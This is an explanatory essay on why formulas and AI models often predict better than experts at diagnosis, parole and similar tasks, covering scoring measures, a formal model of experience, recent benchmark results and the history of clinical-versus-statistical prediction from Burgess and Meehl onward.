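# Why AI predictions beat experts at diagnosis and similar tasks, and where human judgement may keep the advantage

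## Prediction, judgement and what it means to beat an expert

Formulas and artificial-intelligence (AI) systems often predict outcomes better than trained people in medicine, parole decisions and other fields where people assess one case after another. The research goes back to the 1950s, when simple regression equations, which add up a few recorded facts with fixed weights, beat experts at clinical assessments based on a small number of cues. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) finds this surprising, because computers took about another seventy years to catch up with people at many other assessments. Any explanation of why experts lose must therefore also explain why they stayed ahead for so long in so many fields.

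An emergency doctor deciding whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack and a woman choosing between two job offers both have to make predictions, which are estimates of unknown facts or outcomes from available information. The doctor estimates the chance that the patient's heart muscle is dying, and the woman estimates the chance that the smaller firm will still exist in three years. Both also need what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, call judgement, which means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. The doctor has to decide how many needless nights in hospital it would be worth to catch one more heart attack, and the woman has to decide whether she would mind dull work more than a long commute. Her decision is mostly a matter of judgement, whereas the doctor's is mostly a matter of prediction.

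Doctors use the word "judgement" more loosely. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis* (Champetier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses "integrated physician judgment" for what this section calls a prediction. Ninety minutes after a patient arrived, the doctor marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely it was that a sudden shortage of blood to the heart had caused the symptoms.

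A better prediction does not guarantee a better decision, let alone a better result. When an algorithm "beats" an expert, it has usually done so only at prediction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between predictions, decisions and results. Before a trial in the United States, a risk tool may estimate the chance that a defendant will miss the court date or commit a new crime. The judge then chooses between release, release under supervision, money bail and jail, and may disregard the estimate. In a large pilot study of job-seekers, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended a training or employment programme for each person.

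### Who fixes the answer, and who has the information

Whether the patient had a heart attack has an external answer, determined by facts about the world. Champetier and colleagues had reviewers settle it afterwards from all the medical records, including heart imaging and repeated blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. In the smaller of their two groups of patients, 968 of 5,047 (19%) had had a heart attack, and in the larger, 1,386 of 7,583 (18%). The job question and the question of whether someone finds a joke funny have human-defined answers, which depend on what a person thinks or feels. *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication* (Cunningham, 2023) makes a similar distinction between "internal" properties of a message, such as whether a joke is funny, and "external" ones, such as whether a headline is true.

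When human judgement defines the right answer, a machine can beat people only in limited ways. A sentence, for example, means roughly what the average reader takes it to mean, so no machine can improve on that reading. It can only be more consistent than individual readers, or come closer to the experts' reading than amateurs do. According to *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026), language models trained to treat human ratings as the correct answers have rarely exceeded human performance, while models that learn directly from the world can extend what people know.

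Many studies fall between the two kinds of answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, compared doctors with software at reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), the traces of the heart's electrical activity. Whether an artery is blocked is a fact about the patient, but the correct answers came from an expert panel that saw only the ECGs. If the software had detected a blockage that the whole panel missed, it would have been marked wrong.

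Experts and algorithms also rarely work from the same information. The AI model that Champetier and colleagues tested received only ten seconds of ECG. The doctors had the ECG, a first troponin result and what they had learned from examining and questioning the patient, and the model fell short of established clinical assessment. Private information is whatever the human has that the algorithm's data lack. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), a paper on how to detect it, describes an expert who observes two sets of facts, X and U, and an algorithm that receives only X. The expert may use X so badly that she predicts worse than the algorithm overall, and still add something through U that no algorithm could extract from X. With the job offers, nearly everything important is in U.

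Intuitive knowledge is what a person can use when judging a case but cannot state as a rule. Other writers, including Cunningham, call it tacit knowledge. For example, people recognise a familiar face at once but cannot explain how. This knowledge need not rely on private information, since a person and a program receive the same pixels from a photograph.

Records also suffer from what researchers call selective labels, meaning that they include the outcome only for cases in which a human chose to test, release or treat. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court, and an algorithm trained on the court's files lacks that information too.

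### The theory in both halves

An algorithm should have the greatest advantage where people have little reliable intuition and someone has recorded the outcomes of many past cases. A doctor may seldom hear what became of the patients she sent home, so she may learn less from experience than her years of practice suggest. A statistical rule can draw on thousands of past cases. It is a fixed procedure that uses how often outcomes occurred in those cases to turn recorded facts into a prediction. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, contrasts this method with the clinical one, in which a person combines the information in their head. A rule is also free of noise, which is when overall assessments of the same case vary for reasons unrelated to the case. According to *in praise of computation* (2025), formulas beat experts for two reasons: experts are inconsistent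 in this way, and they have cognitive biases.

The same reasoning implies that the algorithm's advantage should shrink, and may reverse, where people know a matter in depth, have information that no record contains, or set the standard of success themselves. The woman with two offers, for example, has spent decades learning what bores her, and no dataset contains that knowledge.

No single paper sets out the whole theory, though Cunningham's notes come closest. In *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, Cunningham (2025) traces both human and AI advantages to experience. He derives from a formal model that, of two agents with the same task, the one that has met more similar tasks is more likely to succeed. He also suggests why people mostly use chatbots for advice and seldom let them decide. If most questions depend heavily on information only the human has, the chatbot's answer will be worse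 than the human's, but the human's answer after consulting the chatbot will be better than either one's answer alone.

"Little reliable intuition" is a matter of degree, and doctors' intuition is better than blind guessing. National Geographic's *Does trusting your doctor’s gut feeling lead to better care?* reports a study in which nurses and doctors predicted with high accuracy which older emergency patients would die or suffer other serious harm within 30 days. The theory requires only that a rule with good records can predict more accurately than they do.

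The word "narrow" in "narrow AI" now describes the task rather than the system. A narrow task has recorded inputs, a short list of possible answers and a fixed way of scoring them. Software for such tasks used to be built for a single purpose, but general models can now do some of them too. In August 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4, a general language model, labelled online content about as well as lightly trained human moderators, though less well than experienced ones. Cunningham makes the same point about discovery: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, served one problem, whereas newer methods built on language models adapt fairly quickly to any problem with a measurable goal. A general model is doing a narrow task when it estimates the chance of a heart attack from an ECG, but not when someone asks it which job to take.

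### How a contest is scored

Suppose 10 of 100 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. A doctor correctly flags 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90.

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. She has 8 correct alarms and 81 correct all-clears, so 89%.
- Sensitivity is the share of real heart attacks that she catches, 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of the other patients whom she correctly clears, 81 of 90, or 90%.

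A colleague who sent all 100 home unexamined would score 90% on accuracy, a point better than she did, with a sensitivity of zero.

The problem is worse in real emergency departments, where the condition is rarer. *Predicting Occlusion Myocardial Infarctions in the Emergency Department Using Artificial Intelligence* found that only 467 (1.9%) of 24,511 patients with chest pain at five Swedish hospitals had a heart attack from a blocked artery. Clearing everybody would therefore be 98.1% accurate. The study's AI model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 97.4%, which works out at an accuracy of about 96.7% across the whole group. The model is useful, but its accuracy is lower than that of clearing everybody.

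Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other, since anyone who raises the alarm more readily will catch more heart attacks but also alarm more healthy people. Choi and colleagues' software caught 96.7% of the major heart attacks in their comparison and the doctors caught 68.3%, but the doctors had higher specificity, at 84.5% to the software's 75.9%. If 20 of every 1,000 patients had such a heart attack, then at those rates the software would miss about one and the doctors about six. The software would also raise about 84 more false alarms, or roughly fifteen for each extra heart attack caught. Whether that trade-off is acceptable is a matter of judgement that the results alone can't settle.

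Researchers can avoid the difficulty by fixing one measure and comparing the other. The Swedish team set their model to the same specificity as the standard ECG criteria for a major heart attack, and the model caught 62% of cases while the criteria caught 27%. Another common measure, the area under the curve (AUC), covers every possible alarm threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In two groups of patients, Champetier and colleagues' ECG model reached 0.78 and 0.84, while a single troponin test reached 0.94 and 0.93.

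An AUC, however, depends only on how patients are ranked, so a forecaster can get a perfect AUC while stating risks that are all far too high. Squared error tests the stated probability. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the patient has a heart attack and 0.64 if he does not; lower is better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected squared error is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the forecaster has no incentive to overstate or understate the risk. With a true chance of 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.3 and 0.30 for a forecast of either 0 or 0.6.

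### Four meanings of beating humans

The claim that a computer is "better than doctors" doesn't specify which doctors. Cunningham's 2023 note on imitation distinguishes four standards, each of which requires the computer's squared error to be no larger than some human benchmark. Suppose that three doctors estimate the probability of a heart attack for two patients, and only the first patient is having one.

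| | Patient 1 (heart attack) | Patient 2 (none) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.185 |
| Doctor B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.130 |
| Doctor C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.305 |
| Average of the three answers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.160 |

In the four standards below, *a* is the correct answer, *h*ᵢ is the answer of expert *i*, and E is the average over questions.

| Standard | Human figure to match | Formally | In the example |
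|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Error of the average expert | meanᵢ E[(*a* − *h*ᵢ)²] | 0.207 |
| Medium | Error of the experts' average answer | E[(*a* − meanᵢ *h*ᵢ)²] | 0.160 |
| Strong | Error of the best expert | minᵢ E[(*a* − *h*ᵢ)²] | 0.130 |
| Super-strong | Error of the best expert on each question | E[minᵢ (*a* − *h*ᵢ)²] | 0.010 |

An algorithm that answered 0.7 and 0.3 would have an error of 0.09. It would beat the average doctor, the doctors' pooled answer and the best doctor, but would do far worse than someone who could take Doctor A's answer for the first patient and Doctor B's for the second.

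The gap between the weak and medium standards, 0.047 here, is exactly the spread of the doctors' answers around their own average. A program that only reproduced that average would therefore beat the average doctor without containing any knowledge the doctors lacked. Either the medium or the strong standard can be the harder one to beat, depending on the doctors' answers. If we remove Doctor C and lower Doctor B's first answer to 0.4, each remaining doctor has an error of 0.185, while their average answer has an error of 0.1225.

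Published wins over experts are often of the weaker kinds. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) quotes researchers whose AI tool did better than two-thirds of radiologists, but not the other third. IEEE Spectrum's *AI-Human “Hive Mind” Diagnoses Pneumonia* describes CheXNet, a Stanford program that had outperformed radiologists at finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. It reports that a system pooling the views of several doctors was 22% more accurate than CheXNet. ScienceBlog describes groups of AI models that outperformed 85% of individual diagnosticians, although humans knew the correct diagnosis in many cases where the models failed completely.

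That last finding may show that people know something the machines don't, but the super-strong standard favours people. If ten of them answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least one will be right 99.9% of the time. A hospital gains nothing from the one correct doctor unless it can tell beforehand which doctor to believe. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses a more practical test, which is whether experts' answers still help to separate the outcomes of cases that look identical to an algorithm. It found that algorithms often did better on average, but that human judgement, in the sense of an overall assessment, could still improve predictions on particular cases that can be identified in advance.

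## Why an algorithm gains when people have little relevant experience

Doctors and algorithms must both use past cases to predict the outcome of a new one, but they have usually learned from different cases. In Cunningham's formal model, people and machines reason in the same way, so any advantage comes from the information each has had.

### A formula for experience

A question in the model is a list *q* of *p* features, each of which counts as +1 or −1. For a patient with chest pain, one feature might be whether the pain spreads to the arm, and another whether the patient is sweating. The true answer *a*, such as a score for the patient's risk, is a weighted sum of the features:

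*a* = *q*₁*w*₁ + *q*₂*w*₂ + … + *q*ₚ*w*ₚ, or *q*′*w* for short.

The weights *w* are facts about the world that nobody observes directly. All agents start with the same belief that each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Each agent then learns the true answers to some questions and infers what it can about the weights.

Suppose a doctor has seen two patients who differed only in whether they were sweating. The answers for the two differ by twice the weight on sweating, so she now knows that weight exactly. She can also answer a new question if she can build it by adding and subtracting multiples of questions she has seen. Mathematicians call everything she can build this way the span of those questions. The error formula then follows in four steps.

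1. Stack the past questions as the rows of a table *Q*. Their true answers are *Qw*.
2. The best estimate of the weights is *ŵ* = *Q*′(*QQ*′)⁻¹*Qw*. If *P* stands for *Q*′(*QQ*′)⁻¹*Q*, then *ŵ* = *Pw*. Multiplying a list by *P* keeps the part that lies in the span of past questions and deletes the rest.
3. For a new question *q*, the error is *q*′*w* − *q*′*ŵ* = *q*′(*I* − *P*)*w*, where *I* is the matrix that leaves a list unchanged. Only the part of the question outside the span contributes to it.
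4. Since the weights are independent and each has variance σ², the expected squared error is σ²‖(*I* − *P*)*q*‖².

The double bars stand for length, so the expected error is σ² times the squared distance from the new question to the span of the old ones. This error is zero for a question inside the span and grows as the question becomes less like those the agent has seen. Averaged over all possible questions, it is σ²(*p* − rank *Q*), where the rank is the number of independent dimensions that the past questions cover.

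With ten features and σ² = 1, an agent with no experience has an average error of 10. A doctor whose experience covers 4 independent dimensions has an average error of 6, and an algorithm whose records cover 9 has an average error of 1. If the doctor covered 9 dimensions and the algorithm 4, their errors would be reversed. The number of cases doesn't affect the error here, so the doctor's would still be 6 after ten thousand patients who repeat the same four patterns.

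An algorithm can lack a dimension even when its records include every feature. Suppose that everyone in the records who took a certain drug also had high blood pressure, and nobody else did. The algorithm can't separate the effects of the two. It makes no error on the half of possible patients in whom the two features agree, and has an expected error of 2 on the half in whom they differ, so its average error is 1. A doctor who has seen the drug and the condition separately may improve the algorithm's answer, although her own average error is six times as large. Cunningham proves that, in general, consulting another agent helps if and only if the part of the question that is unfamiliar to you overlaps with the other agent's experience.

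### Why years of practice may teach so little

Experience counts in the formula only if the agent learns the true answers, and a doctor may see few of the cases that matter. At the Swedish hospitals' rate of 1.9%, a doctor who saw 500 patients with chest pain a year would see only nine or ten heart attacks from a blocked artery, and might never learn of one she had missed.

Weak cues take far longer to learn. Suppose a small feature of the ECG raises the risk from 2% to 3%. A statistician would need about 3,800 patients with the feature and 3,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 500 patients a year, the doctor would need about fifteen years to gather that much evidence, even if they remembered every patient and learned every outcome. A large hospital's database may already hold that many cases.

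Psychologists who studied professionals at work reached a similar view of experience. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who relied on it successfully. When they compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had a real chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. In the handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

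Nurses in newborn intensive care had both reliable cues and the chance to learn them. Some could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Interviewers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular incidents, and some of those cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock-pickers lack reliable cues, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's future value would already have changed its price. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts often lack the chance to learn when they make long-term forecasts, because the feedback on their failures is, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

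People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his hunches come true.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein count medicine as a whole among the fairly regular environments, but doctors' intuition should still be good for some tasks and poor for others. They call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau listed physicians both among the professions with real expertise and among those without it. The theory therefore has to be tested one task at a time rather than on doctors as a group.

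Algorithms have an advantage when an environment's regularities are weak, but not when there are none, because a formula then has nothing to find. Statistical analysis is more likely than a person to detect weak regularities, and an algorithm then uses them consistently, whereas people's assessments are noisy. Kahneman and Klein's example is lending, where defaults are rare and hard to predict, and where algorithms have largely replaced loan officers. They expect people to find strong, simple cues for themselves, given enough experience and quick feedback. The studies they knew that compared clinicians with formulas had not revealed any highly valid cue that the formula used and the clinicians missed. Algorithms also do better than people in very regular environments, such as automatic transport systems at airports, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

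An algorithm also has demanding requirements. Its designers need to know which variables to include, and to have a reliable measure of the outcome and a set of similar cases. The gain must justify the cost, and conditions must not change so fast that the algorithm becomes obsolete.

### Few cues and many cases

The model also helps explain why formulas beat clinicians decades before computers could recognise a dog as well as people do. Cunningham suggests that the early formulas won in fields with few cues (*p*) and many cases (*n*). In perception, *p* is vastly larger than *n*.

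Data from 500 patients can easily cover all ten dimensions of a regression on ten test scores. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each black or white, has a million features, so 10,000 labelled photographs cover at most 1% of the dimensions. By the error formula, an agent that started with no idea of how pictures work would still have at least 99% of its original error after learning from them.

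People do far better than this. Kahneman and Klein point out that a child can tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of examples. This must be because the child does not treat a million pixels as a million unrelated facts. Cunningham's 2025 note distinguishes the surface dimensionality of a question, which is how much it takes to write it down, from the latent dimensionality of the subject, which is how many things vary independently. If only 50 combinations of pixels mattered, and the learner knew which, 50 independent examples would be enough to learn their weights. People already have a good deal of this knowledge when they look at a photograph, but none is built into a simple regression. Neural networks, especially those with the transformer design behind today's language models, changed this because they can generalise from data with very many features.

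The 1950s formulas had a head start because someone had already reduced each patient to a handful of relevant scores. Where nobody could produce such scores, people kept their advantage until machines learned to find the relevant patterns themselves.

### Learning from several people at once

Many algorithms learn from people's writing or labels. If a person records everything she has observed, and an algorithm with the same starting beliefs learns from that record, the algorithm will answer every question exactly as she does. If she records only part of it, the algorithm will generally do worse than she does on questions outside the record.

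Cunningham identifies five ways an algorithm that imitates people can still beat them. It can average out their noise or exploit their tacit knowledge. The other three ways, specialisation, interpolation and different priors, concern what the algorithm can learn from people whose experience differs.

Because experts specialise, an algorithm can imitate a different expert for each question. Suppose paediatric radiologists label scans of children and veterinary radiologists label scans of animals. An algorithm trained on both sets could outperform any single radiologist across the whole collection, using only knowledge that at least one of them already had.

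Interpolation means combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. In Cunningham's example, two people, here called Ana and Ben, face questions with three features. Both have seen (1, 1, 1). Ana has also seen (1, −1, 1), so she can work out the second feature's weight, and Ben has seen (1, 1, −1), so he can work out the third's. Neither can be sure of the answer to (1, −1, −1). An algorithm that learns from both sets of observations can work out all three weights and answer it perfectly.

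This works because Ana and Ben recorded only what they had seen. Cunningham conjectures that if each also wrote down guesses about every other question, the algorithm would learn the average of their beliefs. The table applies the error formula to both situations, with σ² = 1.

| New question | Ana | Ben | Algorithm trained on what they saw | Algorithm trained on all their guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
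| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |

The algorithm trained on guesses still beats both people on average, but it does worse than Ana on the question she had seen and worse than Ben on the one he had seen. Cunningham concludes that language models work as well as they do because people tend to write about what they know. On topics where the people who write the most are the least accurate, as may happen with conspiracy theories, a model that imitates people's writing should do badly.

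Cunningham's real examples of interpolation are modest. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although only 0.02% of its training text was Catalan. It could presumably combine Catalan with facts it had learned from text in other languages. In 2023, he had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer accurately but no human could.

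A prior is what an agent believes before it sees the data, and two agents with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same observations. Suppose the positions of the planets followed a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. A language model trained on centuries of observations might detect it. Cunningham points out that the model's answer would then depend on how the request was worded. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model would imitate an astronomer and give the astronomer's mistaken answer. It would predict the observation itself, and might be right, if asked to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

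### Learning from people or from the world

The Venus example distinguishes an algorithm that learns to predict what people would answer from one that learns to predict what will actually happen. A program trained on radiologists' readings of scans learns to predict those readings. If it is trained on later biopsies instead, it learns to predict the disease itself, and it can identify as cancer a shadow the radiologists ignored. In the error formula, biopsies add new rows to *Q*, whereas more readings by the same radiologists mostly repeat what they already believe.

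Long before language models, programs that played against themselves became better than any human at backgammon, chess and Go, because they could learn directly from whether they won or lost.

Cunningham calls language models trained on human judgement "knowledge-sharing" and those trained directly against the world "knowledge-creating". He expects that one query to a knowledge-sharing model can reveal what an expert would think, and that further queries add little. With a knowledge-creating model, he thinks it may be worth using billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) on one problem. Whether more reasoning can replace new data depends again on latent dimensionality. If a subject has a simple hidden structure, a model can find it by reasoning harder, but if a thousand things vary independently, someone has to measure them.

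The timing of recent discoveries gives this distinction some support. In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that had memorised nearly every known fact had not made a single discovery. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that by August 2026 the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply. Developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the figure rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August, and AI had found at least 18 of the 39. Discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated too, and AI models had settled some well-known open problems.

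METR offers the move from training on human data to training on outcomes as one possible explanation. But it found no clear acceleration in seven long-running series on optimisation, such as training a small language model as quickly as possible or improving a chess engine. The explanation doesn't fit this result well, because a computer can score most attempts at these tasks automatically, so they should suit training on outcomes. METR suggests that people may have put more resources into finding security flaws, that some problems may be harder for language models, or that companies may be keeping their best optimisations secret. The move to training on outcomes therefore explains why discovery became possible better than why it happened first in some areas.

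### Where the assumptions fail

Cunningham's formula assumes that agents observe true answers without noise. Patients with identical records may have different outcomes, and once luck enters, the number of cases matters after all. Suppose an agent repeatedly meets the same kind of patient, and chance adds a variance of *s*² to each outcome. After *n* patients, its expected squared error about the predictable part of the answer is

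*p*σ²*s*² / (*s*² + *np*σ²).

With *p* = 10, σ² = 1 and *s*² = 90, nine-tenths of the variation in outcomes is luck. The error starts at 10, falls to 4.7 after ten patients and reaches 0.09 after a thousand. Dropping this assumption therefore strengthens the case for algorithms with large databases, as long as the recorded outcomes are right on average. The typhoid doctor's recorded outcomes were not right on average, so more of the same data would have made him more confident without making him more accurate.

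The assumption that answers are weighted sums fails whenever the meaning of one cue depends on another. In the nurses' work, for example, a few of the signs of infection in newborns were the opposite of those in adults. Ten features form 45 pairs, so a model that allows for every such interaction has 55 weights to learn. An expert whose experience covers 4 of the 55 dimensions has an average error of 51, and an algorithm whose experience covers 9 averages 46. The algorithm's error is still lower by 5, but the difference is now about 10% instead of sixfold. When cues interact this much, both may predict poorly, and a small difference in starting assumptions could matter more than the difference in experience. Cunningham also notes that yes-or-no outcomes, such as a heart attack, don't fit the formula directly. He suggests treating the weighted sum as the logarithm of the odds, but hasn't worked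 out that version.

The average error of σ²(*p* − rank *Q*) also assumes that every combination of features is equally likely. Real patients are much more alike than that, so a doctor with narrow experience can be excellent at her own hospital. If nine in ten of the doctor's patients fell within her four familiar dimensions, she would make no error on those patients and have an expected error of at most 10 on the others, so her average error would be at most 1.

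The assumption of a shared prior is the least realistic one when comparing people with machines. People's starting beliefs help them with photographs but mislead them on other tasks. In an example from Kahneman and Klein, people are told that a student read fluently at the age of four and asked to guess her final grades at university. Most predict grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. A regression fitted to data on past students would reflect the weak relationship and predict grades closer to the average.

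In the model, each agent also knows how far a question lies from its experience, so it knows when to ask for help. Kahneman and Klein found that people's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether their intuition is right. In the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Feedback from the officer school showed that the predictions were almost worthless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. A person with little relevant experience may therefore overrule an algorithm when she should defer to it.

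### More data but worse extrapolation

Cunningham himself drops the shared prior for language models. He conjectures that they have more data than people but are worse at extrapolating from it, which would make them better at common problems and worse at rare ones. The claim about data is uncontroversial, since models train on far more than a person sees in a lifetime (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). On extrapolation, *Large language models are general but not that general* argues that a typical person can handle a far wider range of tasks than a leading model, despite having read much less.

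The conjecture would explain why a model could pass a professional exam and still be unable to do the job. Exam questions resemble thousands of others in the training data, while a job regularly involves situations specific to one office and its clients. Models should also do better at short tasks than at long ones, because a long task accumulates details that make it less like anything in the training data. Cunningham expects exceptions when a long task splits into separate parts whose results can be added together.

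Some evidence on long tasks is consistent with this. In a July note on measuring the ability of AI agents, METR (2026) describes a "tortoise-hare" pattern in which agents do better than people when the budget for a task is small but worse when it is large. METR considered this accurate for most tasks at the time but warned that it could change.

Results on unfamiliar tasks have shifted against the conjecture much faster. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places a model in new game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that in the spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, against a human baseline of 100%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini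 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

The best models succeeded without trying every option. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared how many actions the model and people needed to complete each level. Once a leading model had learned how an environment worked, it generally finished within the range of human efficiency. The organisers had expected even successful models to need much more exploration than people.

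A defender of the conjecture could reply that the models had simply gained more experience. Developers build many simulated environments for models to practise in, and after enough practice with strange games, a new one might be similar to those a model has already played. Nobody outside the companies can measure how similar, because that depends on what the training data contained. But if practice on some games prepares a model for games it has never seen, it is hard to say in what sense the model still extrapolates worse. The ability to extrapolate also varies a great deal between models. In October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the previous test in the series and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, so poor extrapolation may be a weakness of particular models more than of language models in general.

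## Simple formulas against clinicians and parole psychiatrists

The earliest known comparison between a formula and professionals took place in Illinois, where officials had been selling parole for cash and political favours. The scandal broke in 1926 and led the governor to appoint a commission on parole, according to *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026). One member, the sociologist Ernest Burgess, looked for facts that would predict which prisoners would violate parole.

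Burgess studied the records of 3,000 parolees from three prisons and settled on 21 factors, including age, type of offence and work record. A man scored 1 or 0 on each. As Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, explains the scoring, he got the point if parolees in his category had broken parole less often than parolees overall. Burgess then added up the points. His 1928 report gave the results for 1,000 men, grouped here into fewer rows:

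| Points | Men | Share who broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 10–13 | 395 | 20.0% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Two prison psychiatrists had also classified men as likely to break parole, unlikely to do so, or doubtful. To compare the tally with their judgements, we must choose how many points count as a prediction of success. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, sets the cutoff at ten. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* made such comparisons famous, gave figures that match a cutoff of seven.

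| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Tally, line at ten points | 86% | 51% |
| Tally, line at seven points | 76% | 69% |

With the cutoff at ten, the tally predicted both success and failure at least as well as either psychiatrist. With the cutoff at seven, it was worse at predicting success but much better at predicting failure.

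The comparison is rough. The psychiatrists could set aside the men they were unsure about, and nobody knows how many they set aside, whereas the tally had to classify everyone. On the other hand, if Schuessler describes the scoring correctly, Burgess based the points on how parole had turned out, so he partly fitted the tally to the outcomes it was supposed to predict. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), however, expert opinion decided beforehand which factors were favourable. They also count three psychiatrists.

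The tally was better at ranking men than at classifying them. Since 285 of the 1,000 men broke parole, predicting success for everybody would have been right 71.5% of the time. The tally was right 72.2% of the time with the line at ten and 75.7% with the line at seven. With the line at seven, it made about 15% fewer errors than the blanket prediction. That is typical of early parole research, for which Schuessler reports an average reduction of 16% across 22 published tables.

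The tally also depended on people's assessments of the prisoners, and only the adding up was mechanical. Burgess's factors included a man's personality type, according to a psychiatric examination, and his "social type", such as gangster or hobo.

### Meehl's question

Meehl practised psychotherapy himself and did not want to replace clinicians, whom he thought indispensable for open-ended questions. He asked whether a clinician or a statistical rule predicts more accurately in narrow tasks, where there are only a few possible outcomes. Both must have the same information, so that they differ only in how they combine it, and each is scored on its average accuracy over many cases.

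The information can be of any kind, including a clinician's impressions. One of the studies Meehl reviewed, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, shows why he distinguished between observing and combining information. Skilled readers rated specific features of clients' first interviews, and a crude index of their ratings correlated at 0.52 with the clients' later progress in a new sample of 47. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) When the same readers predicted each client's progress directly from the interviews, their predictions were worthless, and the readers didn't agree with one another.

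Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better, and the exception later turned out to rest on a statistical error. In one of the most lopsided studies, the psychologist Phyllis Wittman used 30 ratings to predict how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Her scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%, based on the hit rates that Grove and Meehl reproduce, weighted by the number of patients in each outcome group. Wittman had decided how much each rating should count by reading earlier studies, not by fitting the scale to her patients.

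Meehl warned against generalising too far. Nearly all the studies tested predictions of success in education or training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. He often knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and some researchers had tested a formula on the same people whose data they had used to build it.

### What the larger reviews found

Later researchers had far more studies to work with. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) focused on statistical formulas in mental health and based their strictest analysis on 48 comparisons, whose results Recht summarises.

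| | Formula clearly better | About equal | Clinicians clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 136 studies | 64 (47%) | 64 (47%) | 8 (6%) |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 48 comparisons | 52% | 38% | 10% |

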